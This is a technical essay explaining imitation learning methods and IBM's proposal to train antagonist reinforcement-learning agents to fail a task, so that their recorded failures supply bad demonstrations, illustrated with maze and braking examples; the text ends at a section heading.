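# Training agents to fail: antagonist reinforcement learning as a source of bad demonstrations for imitation learning

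## What are behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated vehicle, learns a task from recorded demonstrations. Engineers use it when a controller is hard to write by hand or when learning by trial and error would be unsafe. Driving is one of its oldest applications. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) points to ALVINN, an early system by Dean Pomerleau, and a later one from NVIDIA, both of which learned to drive from camera images.

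The examples nearly always show the task going well, so a learner that has seen only safe driving has never seen a crash. Some actions are missing from its data because they are dangerous and others because the driver had no reason to take them, and the learner cannot tell from the data which are which. *Imitation Learning by Action Shaping with Antagonist Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 patent application by Pham, Agravante and colleagues at IBM, proposes filling this gap by training extra agents, called antagonists, to fail the task and recording what they do. The agent that is meant to learn the task safely is called the protagonist. How much the recordings could add depends on how much the established methods already learn from good examples.

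### The maze

Two years before the application appeared, *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) tested a related method on a toy problem that makes the vocabulary concrete. An agent moves around a square world with sides of length 2 and a hole in the middle. It has to reach a target without touching the outer border or the hole, both of which count as walls here.

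The state $s$ is what the agent observes at one moment, here the four numbers that give its own position and the target's. The action $a = (\Delta x, \Delta y)$ is the step it takes next, at most 0.1 long. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, written $\pi_\theta$. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$.

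The reward $R$ is a number that the agent receives after each step. In the 2018 maze it is +10 for reaching the target and −10 for hitting a wall. Every step also costs 0.01, plus 0.01 times the remaining distance to the target. A run ends at the target, at a wall or after 100 steps. To compare whole runs, reinforcement learning adds the rewards up with later ones counting for less, which gives the discounted return:

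$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i R(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1})\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, an agent that reaches the target on its twentieth step collects $10 \times 0.99^{19}$, or about 8.3, minus a few tenths for the steps on the way. One that hits a wall on its twentieth step gets about −8.3, again minus a few tenths. An agent that stands still, one unit from the target, loses only about 1.3 over the full 100 steps. Standing still therefore scores much better than crashing, so an agent that often crashes early in training could learn to stand still. Pham and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which a low collision penalty can produce reckless movement and a high one can discourage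 exploration.

The designer chooses the reward values. *Action Shaping from Demonstration for Fast Reinforcement Learning* (Pham, Agravante and colleagues, 2022), a patent on the same kind of maze, sets the penalty for touching a wall at −200 and the bonus for reaching the target at +100, which gives a different balance between caution and speed for the same task.

One more quantity describes where a policy spends its time. The occupancy measure counts how often a policy visits each state-action pair, again discounting later steps. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

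$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

where $P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$. (The formula assumes a finite number of states and actions, so picture the maze as a fine grid.) If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the discounted return is simply $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a) R(s,a)$, each pair's reward weighted by how often the policy visits it. Each valid occupancy measure also belongs to exactly one policy, so an imitator that matches the expert's occupancy measure everywhere has copied the expert's behaviour.

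Suppose a demonstrator always passes to the left of the hole. Its occupancy measure is then zero along the whole right-hand route and for every step into a wall. A zero means only that the demonstrator does not go there, so it cannot be used to tell a disastrous choice from a perfectly good alternative.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. The procedure cuts the recorded trajectories into $M$ separate state-action pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ and adjusts $\theta$ until the policy reproduces the actions as well as it can. Santana gives the objective in two forms. When the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, BC maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrated ones:

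$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If we treat the pairs as independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product of $M$ terms. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to optimise and has its maximum in the same place. The independence assumption is convenient but false, because consecutive steps through a maze are related.

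When actions are continuous, as in the maze, the network outputs a single predicted action $\mu_\theta(s)$, and BC minimises its average squared distance from the demonstrated one:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert a_i - \mu_\theta(s_i) \rVert^2$$

The same $\theta$ is best under both forms if the policy is a Gaussian distribution centred on $\mu_\theta(s)$ with a fixed spread $\sigma$ in every direction, because $-\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ then equals $\lVert a - \mu_\theta(s) \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant.

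BC learns a policy from the recorded pairs. It needs no reward, and the agent doesn't have to act in the environment while it learns, which is useful when bad actions can do harm. But neither formula has a term for walls. If the demonstrator moves right with the action (0.08, 0), just above a wall, predictions of (0.08, 0.03) and (0.08, −0.03) have the same squared error, 0.0009, although the second moves towards the wall and may end the run.

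### Learning from reward, and learning what the reward was

Reinforcement learning (RL) requires a reward function, which somebody has to write, and an environment to act in, but no demonstrations. The agent learns a policy by trying actions, observing the rewards and shifting towards whatever raises the discounted return. This requires experience, including the experience of hitting walls, which takes only computing time in a simulator but can destroy a physical robot.

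Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as a more generalisable alternative to BC, because it identifies the features of a trajectory that matter to the expert instead of copying the actions. In the maze, those features might be the distances to the target and to the nearest wall, and IRL would output a weight for each. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the solution is not unique, since even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration.

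A reward function does not by itself specify how an agent should act, so users of IRL generally run RL on the learned reward to get a policy. Most IRL methods also need RL to learn the reward. They estimate a reward, train a policy on it, compare the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, revise the estimate and repeat. This repeated training takes a lot of computation, and the learner usually has to act in the environment or have an accurate model of it. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes a method that trains the reward and the policy once each, but most methods still alternate between the two.

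Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced, learns a policy without a separate search for a reward. It trains two networks in alternation, the policy and a classifier called the discriminator, which estimates whether each state-action pair came from the expert or the learner. Each RL step moves the policy towards behaviour that the discriminator is less able to distinguish from the expert's, which in effect brings the policy's occupancy measure closer to the expert's. GAIL needs expert trajectories, but nobody has to write a reward or answer queries during training. It also needs many interactions with the environment. Ho and Ermon found that it took about as many environment samples as RL had needed to train their experts from the true reward.

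*Lagrangian Duality in Reinforcement Learning* (Pasula, 2020) divides learning from demonstration into behavioural cloning (BC), inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and adversarial imitation. In their standard forms, all three treat an expert's demonstrations as behaviour to reproduce or explain, and none accepts demonstrations labelled as behaviour to avoid.

### Good and bad demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded state-action pair or a trajectory of such pairs. The 2022 patent by Pham and colleagues defines a good demonstration as a pair that a proficient agent produces while attempting the task, and a bad demonstration as a pair that an agent produces "towards failing the task". Other papers call bad demonstrations negative, undesirable or non-preferred.

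Neither good nor bad demonstrations have to be optimal. For the 2018 maze, Pham and colleagues had a person steer the agent with a mouse for 500 runs, without instructing them to take the shortest path. A run that wanders and then reaches the target is still good. A bad demonstration does not have to show the fastest failure or the hardest collision either, so an agent that drifts for 80 steps and then touches a wall has still produced one.

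How much a detour matters depends on what the demonstrations are for. BC copies the detour. Santana notes that BC assumes the expert acts optimally, and that perfectly imitating a clumsy demonstrator still produces clumsy behaviour. The IBM group instead wanted to learn from both kinds of demonstration which actions an agent may take in a given state, and to leave the choice among those actions to RL. For that purpose, a detour is nearly as informative as a direct route, because each step is an example of an action the agent can safely take.

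"Towards failing" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters in practice. The patent's definition depends on what the agent was trying to do. The 2018 paper begins with a similarly loose definition but then adopts a stricter one based on consequences, under which an action is bad if failure is unavoidable once the agent has taken it, and good if the agent can still recover. If an agent starts half a unit from a wall and walks towards it in steps of 0.1, every step is bad when judged by intent, but only the last is bad when judged by consequence, because the agent could have turned round at any earlier point.

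When the agent has momentum, more of the actions in a failing trajectory contribute to the failure. In a harder version of the maze, the agent controls forces instead of positions, so it cannot stop at once, and an action can make a collision unavoidable several steps before it happens. Pham and colleagues give the example of accelerating after the minimum braking distance has passed. Labelling a failing agent's entire trajectory as bad will therefore mislabel some harmless actions, and how many depends on the dynamics of the task.

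### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Papers on imitation learning use the word "adversarial" for three quite different setups, and the title does not always make clear which one is meant.

In the IBM application, the adversary is an agent trained with RL to fail the protagonist's task. It only generates recordings, which are known to show failure, and does not fight or interfere with the protagonist.

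In GAIL, the opponent is a classifier trained only to distinguish expert behaviour from the learner's, while the learner is trained to make the two hard to tell apart. The classifier does not act in the maze and is not rewarded or penalised when the agent hits a wall. The learner can therefore be penalised as much for an unusual but safe route as for a collision, if the expert did neither.

In the remaining usage, which comes from security, the adversary is a person or system that plants misleading examples in the training data. In *Divide and Repair*, Dasgupta (2023) studied demonstrators who alter parts of correct trajectories, sometimes only a few moves at critical points, so that a learner that uses the data unchecked picks up the wrong behaviour. His defence splits each trajectory into segments, compares them with a small set of trusted demonstrations and discards the suspicious segments.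 He tested it on LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game.

A trajectory planted by an attacker could be identical to one produced by an antagonist, but the two are labelled differently. The attacker passes failure off as competent behaviour, so the defender has to find and remove it. The learner can keep and use the antagonist's trajectory because it is labelled as a failure.

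## Why can good demonstrations alone leave dangerous actions open?

An action missing from good demonstrations may be dangerous or merely unneeded, and recording more good demonstrations does not show which. If the right-hand route in the maze had a second hole that only the demonstrator knew about, the recordings would look the same as if that route were clear.

More generally, suppose a learner is looking for a rule that gives, for each state $s$, the set $A(s)$ of actions that are safe to take. A good demonstration $(s, a)$ eliminates every rule that forbids $a$ in $s$. It never eliminates a rule for permitting too much, so the rule that permits every action in every state fits any set of good demonstrations, however large. The strictest rule, which permits only the recorded actions, fits as well, and so does every rule in between. A bad demonstration $(s, b)$ eliminates all the rules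 that permit $b$ in $s$, including the one that permits everything. (This holds if the label is based on consequences. One based on intent may eliminate the correct rule too.)

### Gold's theorem

The best-known version of this argument is E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem on learning a language from examples of its sentences. A language here is a set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary picks one and presents its strings one at a time, in any order and with any repeats, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, it always names the right one.

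*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) states the theorem for a chain of ever larger finite languages $L_1 \subset L_2 \subset \dots$ and the infinite language $L_\infty$ that contains all their strings. No algorithm can identify every language in this collection from positive examples alone.

Johnson (2004) gives a nontechnical version of the proof in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. The adversary repeats the strings of $L_1$ until the learner settles on $L_1$, then does the same with $L_2$, and so on up the chain. If the learner never settles on some $L_n$, the adversary repeats the strings of $L_n$ forever, and the learner has failed on $L_n$. If the learner settles on every language in the chain, it changes its guess infinitely often while it sees every string of $L_\infty$, so it has failed on $L_\infty$.

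Labelled negative examples make the problem easy. The learner guesses $L_\infty$ until one of that language's strings is labelled invalid. That label shows that the target is finite, so the learner then guesses the smallest candidate that contains all the valid strings so far. Kalavasis and colleagues attribute the difficulty without negative examples to over-generalisation, because a learner that guesses too large a language never receives a counterexample. The rule that permits everything has the same problem, with state-action pairs in place of strings and sets of safe pairs in place of languages.

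Gold's theorem doesn't apply to the maze on a fine grid, however. The theorem is about collections of languages with a particular structure, and Gold also proved that a learner can identify any language in a finite collection from positive examples. The gridded maze has finitely many state-action pairs and therefore finitely many possible rules. A learner could guess that exactly the pairs it has seen are safe, and it would eventually be right, provided that the demonstrator eventually took every safe step. But real demonstrations are worse in this respect than Gold's examples, which must eventually include every sentence in the language, because someone who wants to reach the target has no reason to try every harmless detour.

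In other respects Gold's standard is much stricter than anything a robot has to meet. The learner has unlimited time, but it must be exactly right for every possible order of examples. Johnson makes this objection to the theorem's use in psychology as evidence that children must be born with knowledge of grammar. Children only need to learn something close to their language, from normal speech, within a few years. He compares the theorem to Gödel's, which proves that no calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but doesn't make calculators less useful. An engineer could likewise reply that an approximately correct rule is good enough and that nobody is choosing the demonstrations to fool the robot.

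A 1987 result by Balas Natarajan, which Kalavasis and colleagues also cite, partly answers this reply. Natarajan required only an approximately correct rule and found that even half-planes cannot be learned from positive examples alone. Close to a straight wall in the maze, the safe steps are those that end on the near side of a line, so they form roughly a half-plane. A learner shown only safe steps cannot tell whether the line lies just beyond them or much further away.

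An imitator, however, may not need to know where safe behaviour ends, since it only has to behave safely itself. Research on language learning makes a similar distinction. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable list of candidate languages, some algorithm eventually produces only new, valid strings, even when no algorithm can identify the language. Checking another generator's strings is harder. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved that detecting whether a language model ever produces invalid output is exactly as hard as identifying the language if the detector sees only positive examples, but is always possible if it also sees labelled negative ones.

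Good demonstrations may be enough to train an agent to copy a driver but not to assess a manoeuvre the driver never tried. The IBM group's method has to assess such manoeuvres, because its learned constraints apply to any action the RL agent might take.

### What cloning already rules out

Behavioural cloning (BC) fits a policy rather than a rule about what is safe. The policy's probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the demonstrated action lowers the total for all the others.

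Suppose an agent can move in four directions and the expert moves right in all 100 recordings of a certain state. An untrained policy that gives each direction a probability of 0.25 has a log-likelihood of $100 \ln 0.25$, or about −139. Raising the probability of moving right to 0.99 raises the log-likelihood to about −1 and leaves 0.01 for the other three directions combined. If moving down would hit a wall, the clone will hardly ever do it, although nobody has told it about the wall. It will hardly ever take the harmless alternatives either, but an imitator usually doesn't need them. So in states that the expert visited often, the argument from missing actions is much weaker against BC than against a learner that tries to work out which actions are allowed.

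The argument still has some force when a clone gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99, because the remaining 0.01 has to go somewhere. Suppose two clones face a task of 100 steps, and in every state each puts 0.99 on the expert's action and 0.01 on one other action. That other action is a harmless sidestep for the first clone and a step into a wall for the second. Both clones have the same loss, $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 per step. Over 100 steps, the first makes one sidestep on average, while the second finishes safely with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ and so has a 63% chance of hitting the wall.

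To get that chance down to 1%, the crashing clone would have to take the fatal action less than about once in 10,000 steps. More training on good demonstrations may well lower its error rate, but the loss has no term for severity, so it penalizes the fatal error no more than the harmless one. A bad demonstration of the step into the wall would immediately distinguish the two clones.

Squared error, the usual loss for continuous actions, can even train the clone to take an action that nobody demonstrated. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and half the experts steer 30 degrees to the left of it and half steer 30 degrees to the right. A clone that outputs a single angle minimises its average squared error at the mean, zero degrees, so it drives into the obstacle. Its average squared error there is $30^2 = 900$. If it copied the left-turning experts instead, it would have no error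 on half the data and $60^2 = 3600$ on the other half, an average of 1800, which is twice as much. More demonstrations in the same proportions would leave the minimum at zero degrees.

The argument about probabilities fails here because a Gaussian policy cannot represent what the experts did. It has one peak, and the best fit puts that peak between the two groups. If the agent instead chose from three actions (left, straight and right), maximum likelihood would assign them probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the problem would disappear without any bad demonstrations.

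### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

All these examples come from states that the experts visited. In other states, a clone's action probabilities still sum to one, but no training example has raised the probability of the right action, so the clone's behaviour depends on how the network generalises. One mistake can take the clone into such a state, where it is likely to make more.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

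$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the clone's expected total cost over $T$ steps, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the clone picks the wrong action, averaged over the states that the expert visits. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the clone can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect.

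For example, a clone that makes its first mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task. In a task twice as long, the average is 18.8, nearly four times as many. A clone that recovered immediately would average only 0.1 and 0.2 steps off course in the same two tasks. The bound is tight because in some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically.

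Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy then performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert states what it would have done in each state that the policy reached.
4. The algorithm adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on all of it and returns to step 2.

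The training data thus comes to include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, each with the expert's way out of it. With enough rounds, some policy in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected over all $N$ rounds. The new quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put any mistake right within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. After an irreversible mistake, every remaining step may be lost, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of action that a safety engineer worries about most.

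In tests on two video games, DAgger did much better than BC. The first was Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A human expert provided the steering, and the learner predicted it with a linear function of the pixels in a small image. BC did not improve with more laps of data, because most of the expert's laps were alike and contained no examples of recovery. DAgger collected one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart had stopped falling off.

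The second game was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the policy cloned from it had no examples of Mario standing right up against one, and he often got stuck there. Adding more of the expert's runs did not help here either, while policies trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck.

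Two later papers revise the quadratic bound in opposite directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that BC can often avoid quadratic growth using only the expert's recordings, provided that it minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the same as maximising the log-likelihood. The standard analysis bounds the clone's shortfall in reward at about $RT \ln|\Pi| / n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from and $R$ is the largest total reward in one run. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of about $R \ln|\Pi| / n$, without the factor $T$. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$, and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically.

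The improvement comes roughly from treating each trajectory as a whole. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the log losses over a trajectory's steps sum to the negative log of the probability that the clone reproduces the entire trajectory. A policy with a low total loss therefore seldom leaves the expert's path, and leaving it reduces the total reward by at most $R$.

This requires a deterministic expert, a learner's policy class that contains the expert's policy, and a learner that uses the same parameters at every time step instead of fitting a separate policy for each. For experts that act randomly, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable when rewards arrive at every step. Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. Once they had put the rewards on a common scale,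 the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that this kind of guarantee does not carry over to continuous actions with a deterministic expert. The proof requires the clone to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. With a continuous steering angle, the clone will nearly always be slightly off, and the proof's distance measure counts two deterministic policies as completely different even when their actions are almost the same.

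They then prove that in the worst case the error grows exponentially with the length of the task. If each step multiplied the error by 1.1, for instance, a deviation of one millimetre would grow to almost 14 metres in 100 steps. The result is surprising because it holds even for stable systems, in which disturbances die away by themselves, and for an expert that also keeps the system stable.

The proof uses two systems with an expert for each. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information for the learner to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. A learner that imitates well on the recorded states therefore makes one of the systems unstable. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's data, including inverse reinforcement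 learning without further interaction, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and either deterministic or equally random in every state.

The two papers are compatible because exponential growth is a worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also has continuous actions, but its clone did not get worse on longer tasks. An engineer with only good demonstrations would still have to know which case applies.

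### What can be repaired without bad demonstrations

More good data helps most when Foster and colleagues' conditions hold. A clone that almost never leaves the expert's path almost never takes a fatal action, whether or not anyone has labelled it as fatal. But this protection requires many demonstrations, because it limits harmless departures as well as fatal ones. With a million candidate policies, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 13.8, so, ignoring constant factors, 1,000 trajectories would limit the chance of leaving the path during a run to around 1.4%. Limiting it to one in a million would take nearly 14 million trajectories.

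If the conditions fail, more data of the same kind may not help. The kart's linear controller, for example, probably could not have reproduced a human driver however much data it was given. The choice of good data also matters. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain BC avoids serious compounding errors if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough and the expert's corrections keep the system stable. A demonstrator who sometimes wanders off the ideal line and returns may therefore be more useful than one who drives perfectly.

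Richer policy classes solve the averaging problem, since a policy whose action distribution has two peaks can go left or right without going straight. A popular choice is a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps into an action. Roboticists usually justify such policies by the need to represent several strategies at once, but Simchowitz and colleagues found them useful even with a single, deterministic expert. On a system they designed to be difficult, BC with squared error drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and one that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better still. But in the long run, all the learned policies did worse than applying no control, which was safe because the system was stable. In an unstable system, exponential growth in error is unavoidable in the worst case for any policy class unless the learner can interact with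 the expert or the environment.

Corrections from the expert provide that interaction. They take the expert's time, although they would take less if the imitator queried the expert only when its uncertainty was high. They also require letting an unfinished policy make mistakes. In the kart game a fall is harmless, because the game puts the kart back in the middle of the track. Training with a real vehicle would require a simulator or a human ready to take over.

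Corrections also don't account for how severe a mistake is. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive along the edge of a cliff. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is to keep going straight, which is easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore have a low error rate over the whole run.

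Their solution, AggreVaTe, measures how serious mistakes are. It runs the current policy up to a random moment, tries an action, hands control to the expert and adds up the penalties over the rest of the run. It then trains the next policy to choose actions with low recorded totals. Going over the edge leads to a high total however well the expert drives afterwards, so the policy learns to avoid it.

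However, the costs assume that an expert is driving, which can mislead a weaker driver. If the expert's quickest route is a narrow road between two cliffs, AggreVaTe will favour it even when the learner cannot stay on it and could have taken a longer, safer road. The algorithm also has to send the car over a cliff to learn the cost of doing so, at least in simulation, unless the expert can estimate that cost.

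## How does an agent trained to fail produce bad demonstrations?

AggreVaTe learns what a fall costs only when one of the actions it tries at random happens to cause one. IBM's proposal is to train agents that seek out failures deliberately. The abstract of the application by Pham and colleagues, published as US 2020/0034706 A1, describes a procedure with three steps:

1. A processor reads the protagonist's environment.
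2. It trains several antagonists with RL to fail the task in that environment.
3. It runs the trained antagonists in the same environment and collects their behaviour as bad demonstrations.

The application became US patent 11,537,872 on 27 December 2022, according to *Don Joven Ravoy Agravante*, Patent Leaderboard's list of one inventor's patents. A grant means the patent office accepted the invention as new and non-obvious, but the office does not require an experiment showing that the method works better than the alternatives.

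Because the antagonists train in the protagonist's own environment, their recordings have the same states, actions and dynamics as the protagonist's and can go into one dataset with the good demonstrations. A recording of a car with worse brakes would be less useful, because some of its fatal actions would be harmless for the protagonist.

### Why the simple maze needed no antagonist

In the 2018 paper, Pham and colleagues at IBM used an easier way to get bad demonstrations for the position-controlled maze. They sampled other possible steps from each state in the 500 human-guided runs and labelled a step as bad if it immediately ended in failure. They also reversed the person's steps, so if the person had moved right, moving back left from the new position counted as bad. The two methods produced 15,994 bad demonstrations, to go with 7,228 good ones.

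The reversed steps are doubtful examples of danger. Each one returns the agent to a position it has just occupied safely, and the paper defines a step as good or bad by its consequences, so a reversed step counts as good. If every good step contributed one reversal, reversals would make up about 45% of the bad demonstrations. They may help an agent make progress by discouraging it from turning back, but the limits learned from them are not purely safety limits.

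Pham and colleagues say that the shortcuts work only because the maze is simple. Many tasks have no obvious equivalent of reversing a step, and sampling soon becomes impractical when states and actions have many dimensions. An action's effects may also appear only many steps later, so testing one step at a time would miss them. In their 2022 patent, they use the same shortcuts for the maze example, but for the general method they assume that bad demonstrations are available. Antagonists could supply these demonstrations in harder tasks, because they use RL to search for whole sequences of actions that lead to failure.

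### What to reward

The abstract does not specify the antagonists' reward, number or starting states. An engineer has to infer the effects of these choices from how RL generally behaves, and the maze is a convenient place to start.

One option is to multiply every term of the protagonist's reward by −1. In the 2018 maze, an antagonist would then gain 10 for hitting a wall, and the small penalty for each step would become a small bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a crash by one step reduces its value by 1%, or 0.1. The bonus for the extra step is less than 0.04 anywhere in the maze, so the best policy is to crash as soon as possible.

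Reversing the reward in the 2022 patent can have a different result. There the protagonist loses its full distance to the target at each step and 200 for hitting a wall. An antagonist with the reversed reward gains that distance at each step and 200 for a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99 again, delaying the crash by one step lowers the crash's value by 2, so the antagonist does better to delay if it is more than about two units from the target, which is possible near the opposite corner of the maze. Its recordings could then consist mostly of harmless steps in a far corner.

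The problem is worse if the protagonist's reward has no penalty for accidents. If a car earns reward only for progress along the road, an antagonist trained on the negated reward might back up slowly or stay parked. It would fail the task without showing the protagonist anything dangerous.

The other option is to reward failure itself, for example with +1 when a failure signal indicates a collision and 0 at every other step. The distance to the target then doesn't affect the reward, and discounting still favours early crashes. The engineer can also choose which failures to reward, and can exclude running out of time.

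This reward is sparse, however. Random steps in the maze soon hit a wall, but an antagonist driving a car with automatic emergency braking might practise for a long time without a collision to learn from. A bonus for getting close to obstacles would give it more guidance, but the antagonist might then stay next to a wall and collect the bonus indefinitely.

Even a well-chosen reward can produce uninformative failures. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial* (2019) describes using RL to train simulated cars to cause failures in another car that follows fixed rules. Purely adversarial training often led to obvious and trivial failures. For example, if several cars deliberately drive at the rule-based car, it will crash whatever its rules are, so the crash is useless for improving them.

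Those adversaries interfere with the car under test. An IBM antagonist controls the failing agent itself, so it can cause a crash even more easily, by steering straight into the nearest wall. Such a crash is useful because a learner needs some examples of collisions, but the thousandth recording of the same collision adds very little.

### Why train several, and where should they start?

The abstract calls for several antagonists without giving a reason. A plausible one is coverage, the extent to which the recordings include the different situations and kinds of failure that matter. RL normally trains one policy to get a high return, which doesn't require that policy to fail in many different ways.

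Suppose an agent starts three steps from the outer border of the maze and five steps from the hole. With a reward of +1 for failing and a discount factor of 0.99, hitting the border on the third step gives a discounted return of $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$, and falling into the hole on the fifth gives $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$. The difference is small, but an antagonist that has learned the best policy will choose the border every time, so none of its recordings from that starting position will end in the hole.

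Training more antagonists in the same way may produce more of the same recordings. If each of ten antagonists had an independent 20% chance of learning to fall into the hole, the chance that none did would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. But 20% is optimistic when the border is closer than the hole. If the chance is 1% instead, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten will learn to fall in.

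Giving the antagonists different goals would probably be better. One could get a reward only for hitting the border and another only for falling into the hole, or each new antagonist could get a smaller reward for failures that earlier ones had already found. The first approach requires the engineer to know the kinds of failure in advance, while the second requires a measure of how similar two failures are.

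Training is another source of variety, because a half-trained antagonist fails in clumsier and less predictable ways than a fully trained one. The procedure described in the abstract collects demonstrations by running the antagonists after training, but an engineer could also keep some runs from earlier in training.

In their 2018 paper, Pham and colleagues at IBM mention earlier work by Pinto and colleagues, who trained a controller together with an adversary that learned the most damaging disturbances. Pham's group notes that such disturbances could serve as bad demonstrations, but they wanted a range of failures, including any action that leads to a collision, not just the one with the greatest impact.

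Starting states also limit coverage, because an antagonist can record only the states it reaches before it fails. If every run starts with a car parked beside a wall, the quickest failure is a collision at walking pace. The antagonist will then never reach motorway speed, where the protagonist may later spend most of its time. Adding more antagonists would not help if they all started in the same place and got the most reward by failing quickly.

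The maze task largely avoids this problem because the agent and the target start each run in random positions. In other tasks, an engineer could start antagonists from states taken from good runs, such as a car already moving at speed in traffic. The data would then include a good and a bad action from the same state, which would show where safe behaviour ends much more precisely than two examples from different states. However, this requires a simulator that can restore a chosen state, which can't be done on a real road.

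### Which action caused the crash?

A recording that ends in a crash shows that something went wrong but not when. Suppose a car can brake at no more than 2 m/s² and will have 10 m left before a wall after its next action. At speed $v$ it needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2}$$

metres to stop. If the action leaves the car travelling at 6 m/s, it needs 9 m and can stop in time. At 7 m/s it needs 12.25 m, so a crash is already unavoidable. Even with full braking from then on, the car will reach the wall two seconds later and hit it at 3 m/s. The bad action therefore comes well before the collision.

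Now suppose an antagonist starts at rest, 34.5 m from the wall, and chooses one action per second. It always accelerates, gaining 1 m/s each time, and hits the wall during its ninth action:

| Action | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Can it still stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 m/s | 26.5 m | 4 m | Yes |
| 5 | 5 m/s | 22 m | 6.25 m | Yes |
| 6 | 6 m/s | 16.5 m | 9 m | Yes |
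| 7 | 7 m/s | 10 m | 12.25 m | No |
| 8 | 8 m/s | 2.5 m | 16 m | No |
| 9 | Crash | 0 m | – | No |

The first three actions, which the table omits, are harmless too. If we label the whole run as bad, six of the nine labels are wrong when judged by consequence. If we label only the last action as bad, we miss the seventh action, which decided the outcome. At that point the antagonist could have held its speed at 6 m/s, which would have left 10.5 m, enough room to stop.

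From the six wrong labels, a protagonist might learn that pulling away from rest is dangerous when the car is more than 30 m from a wall, and a car that never pulls away cannot complete its task. Adding more runs by the same antagonist would reinforce the mistake unless the training data also included good demonstrations of pulling away.

### Testing whether an agent could have recovered

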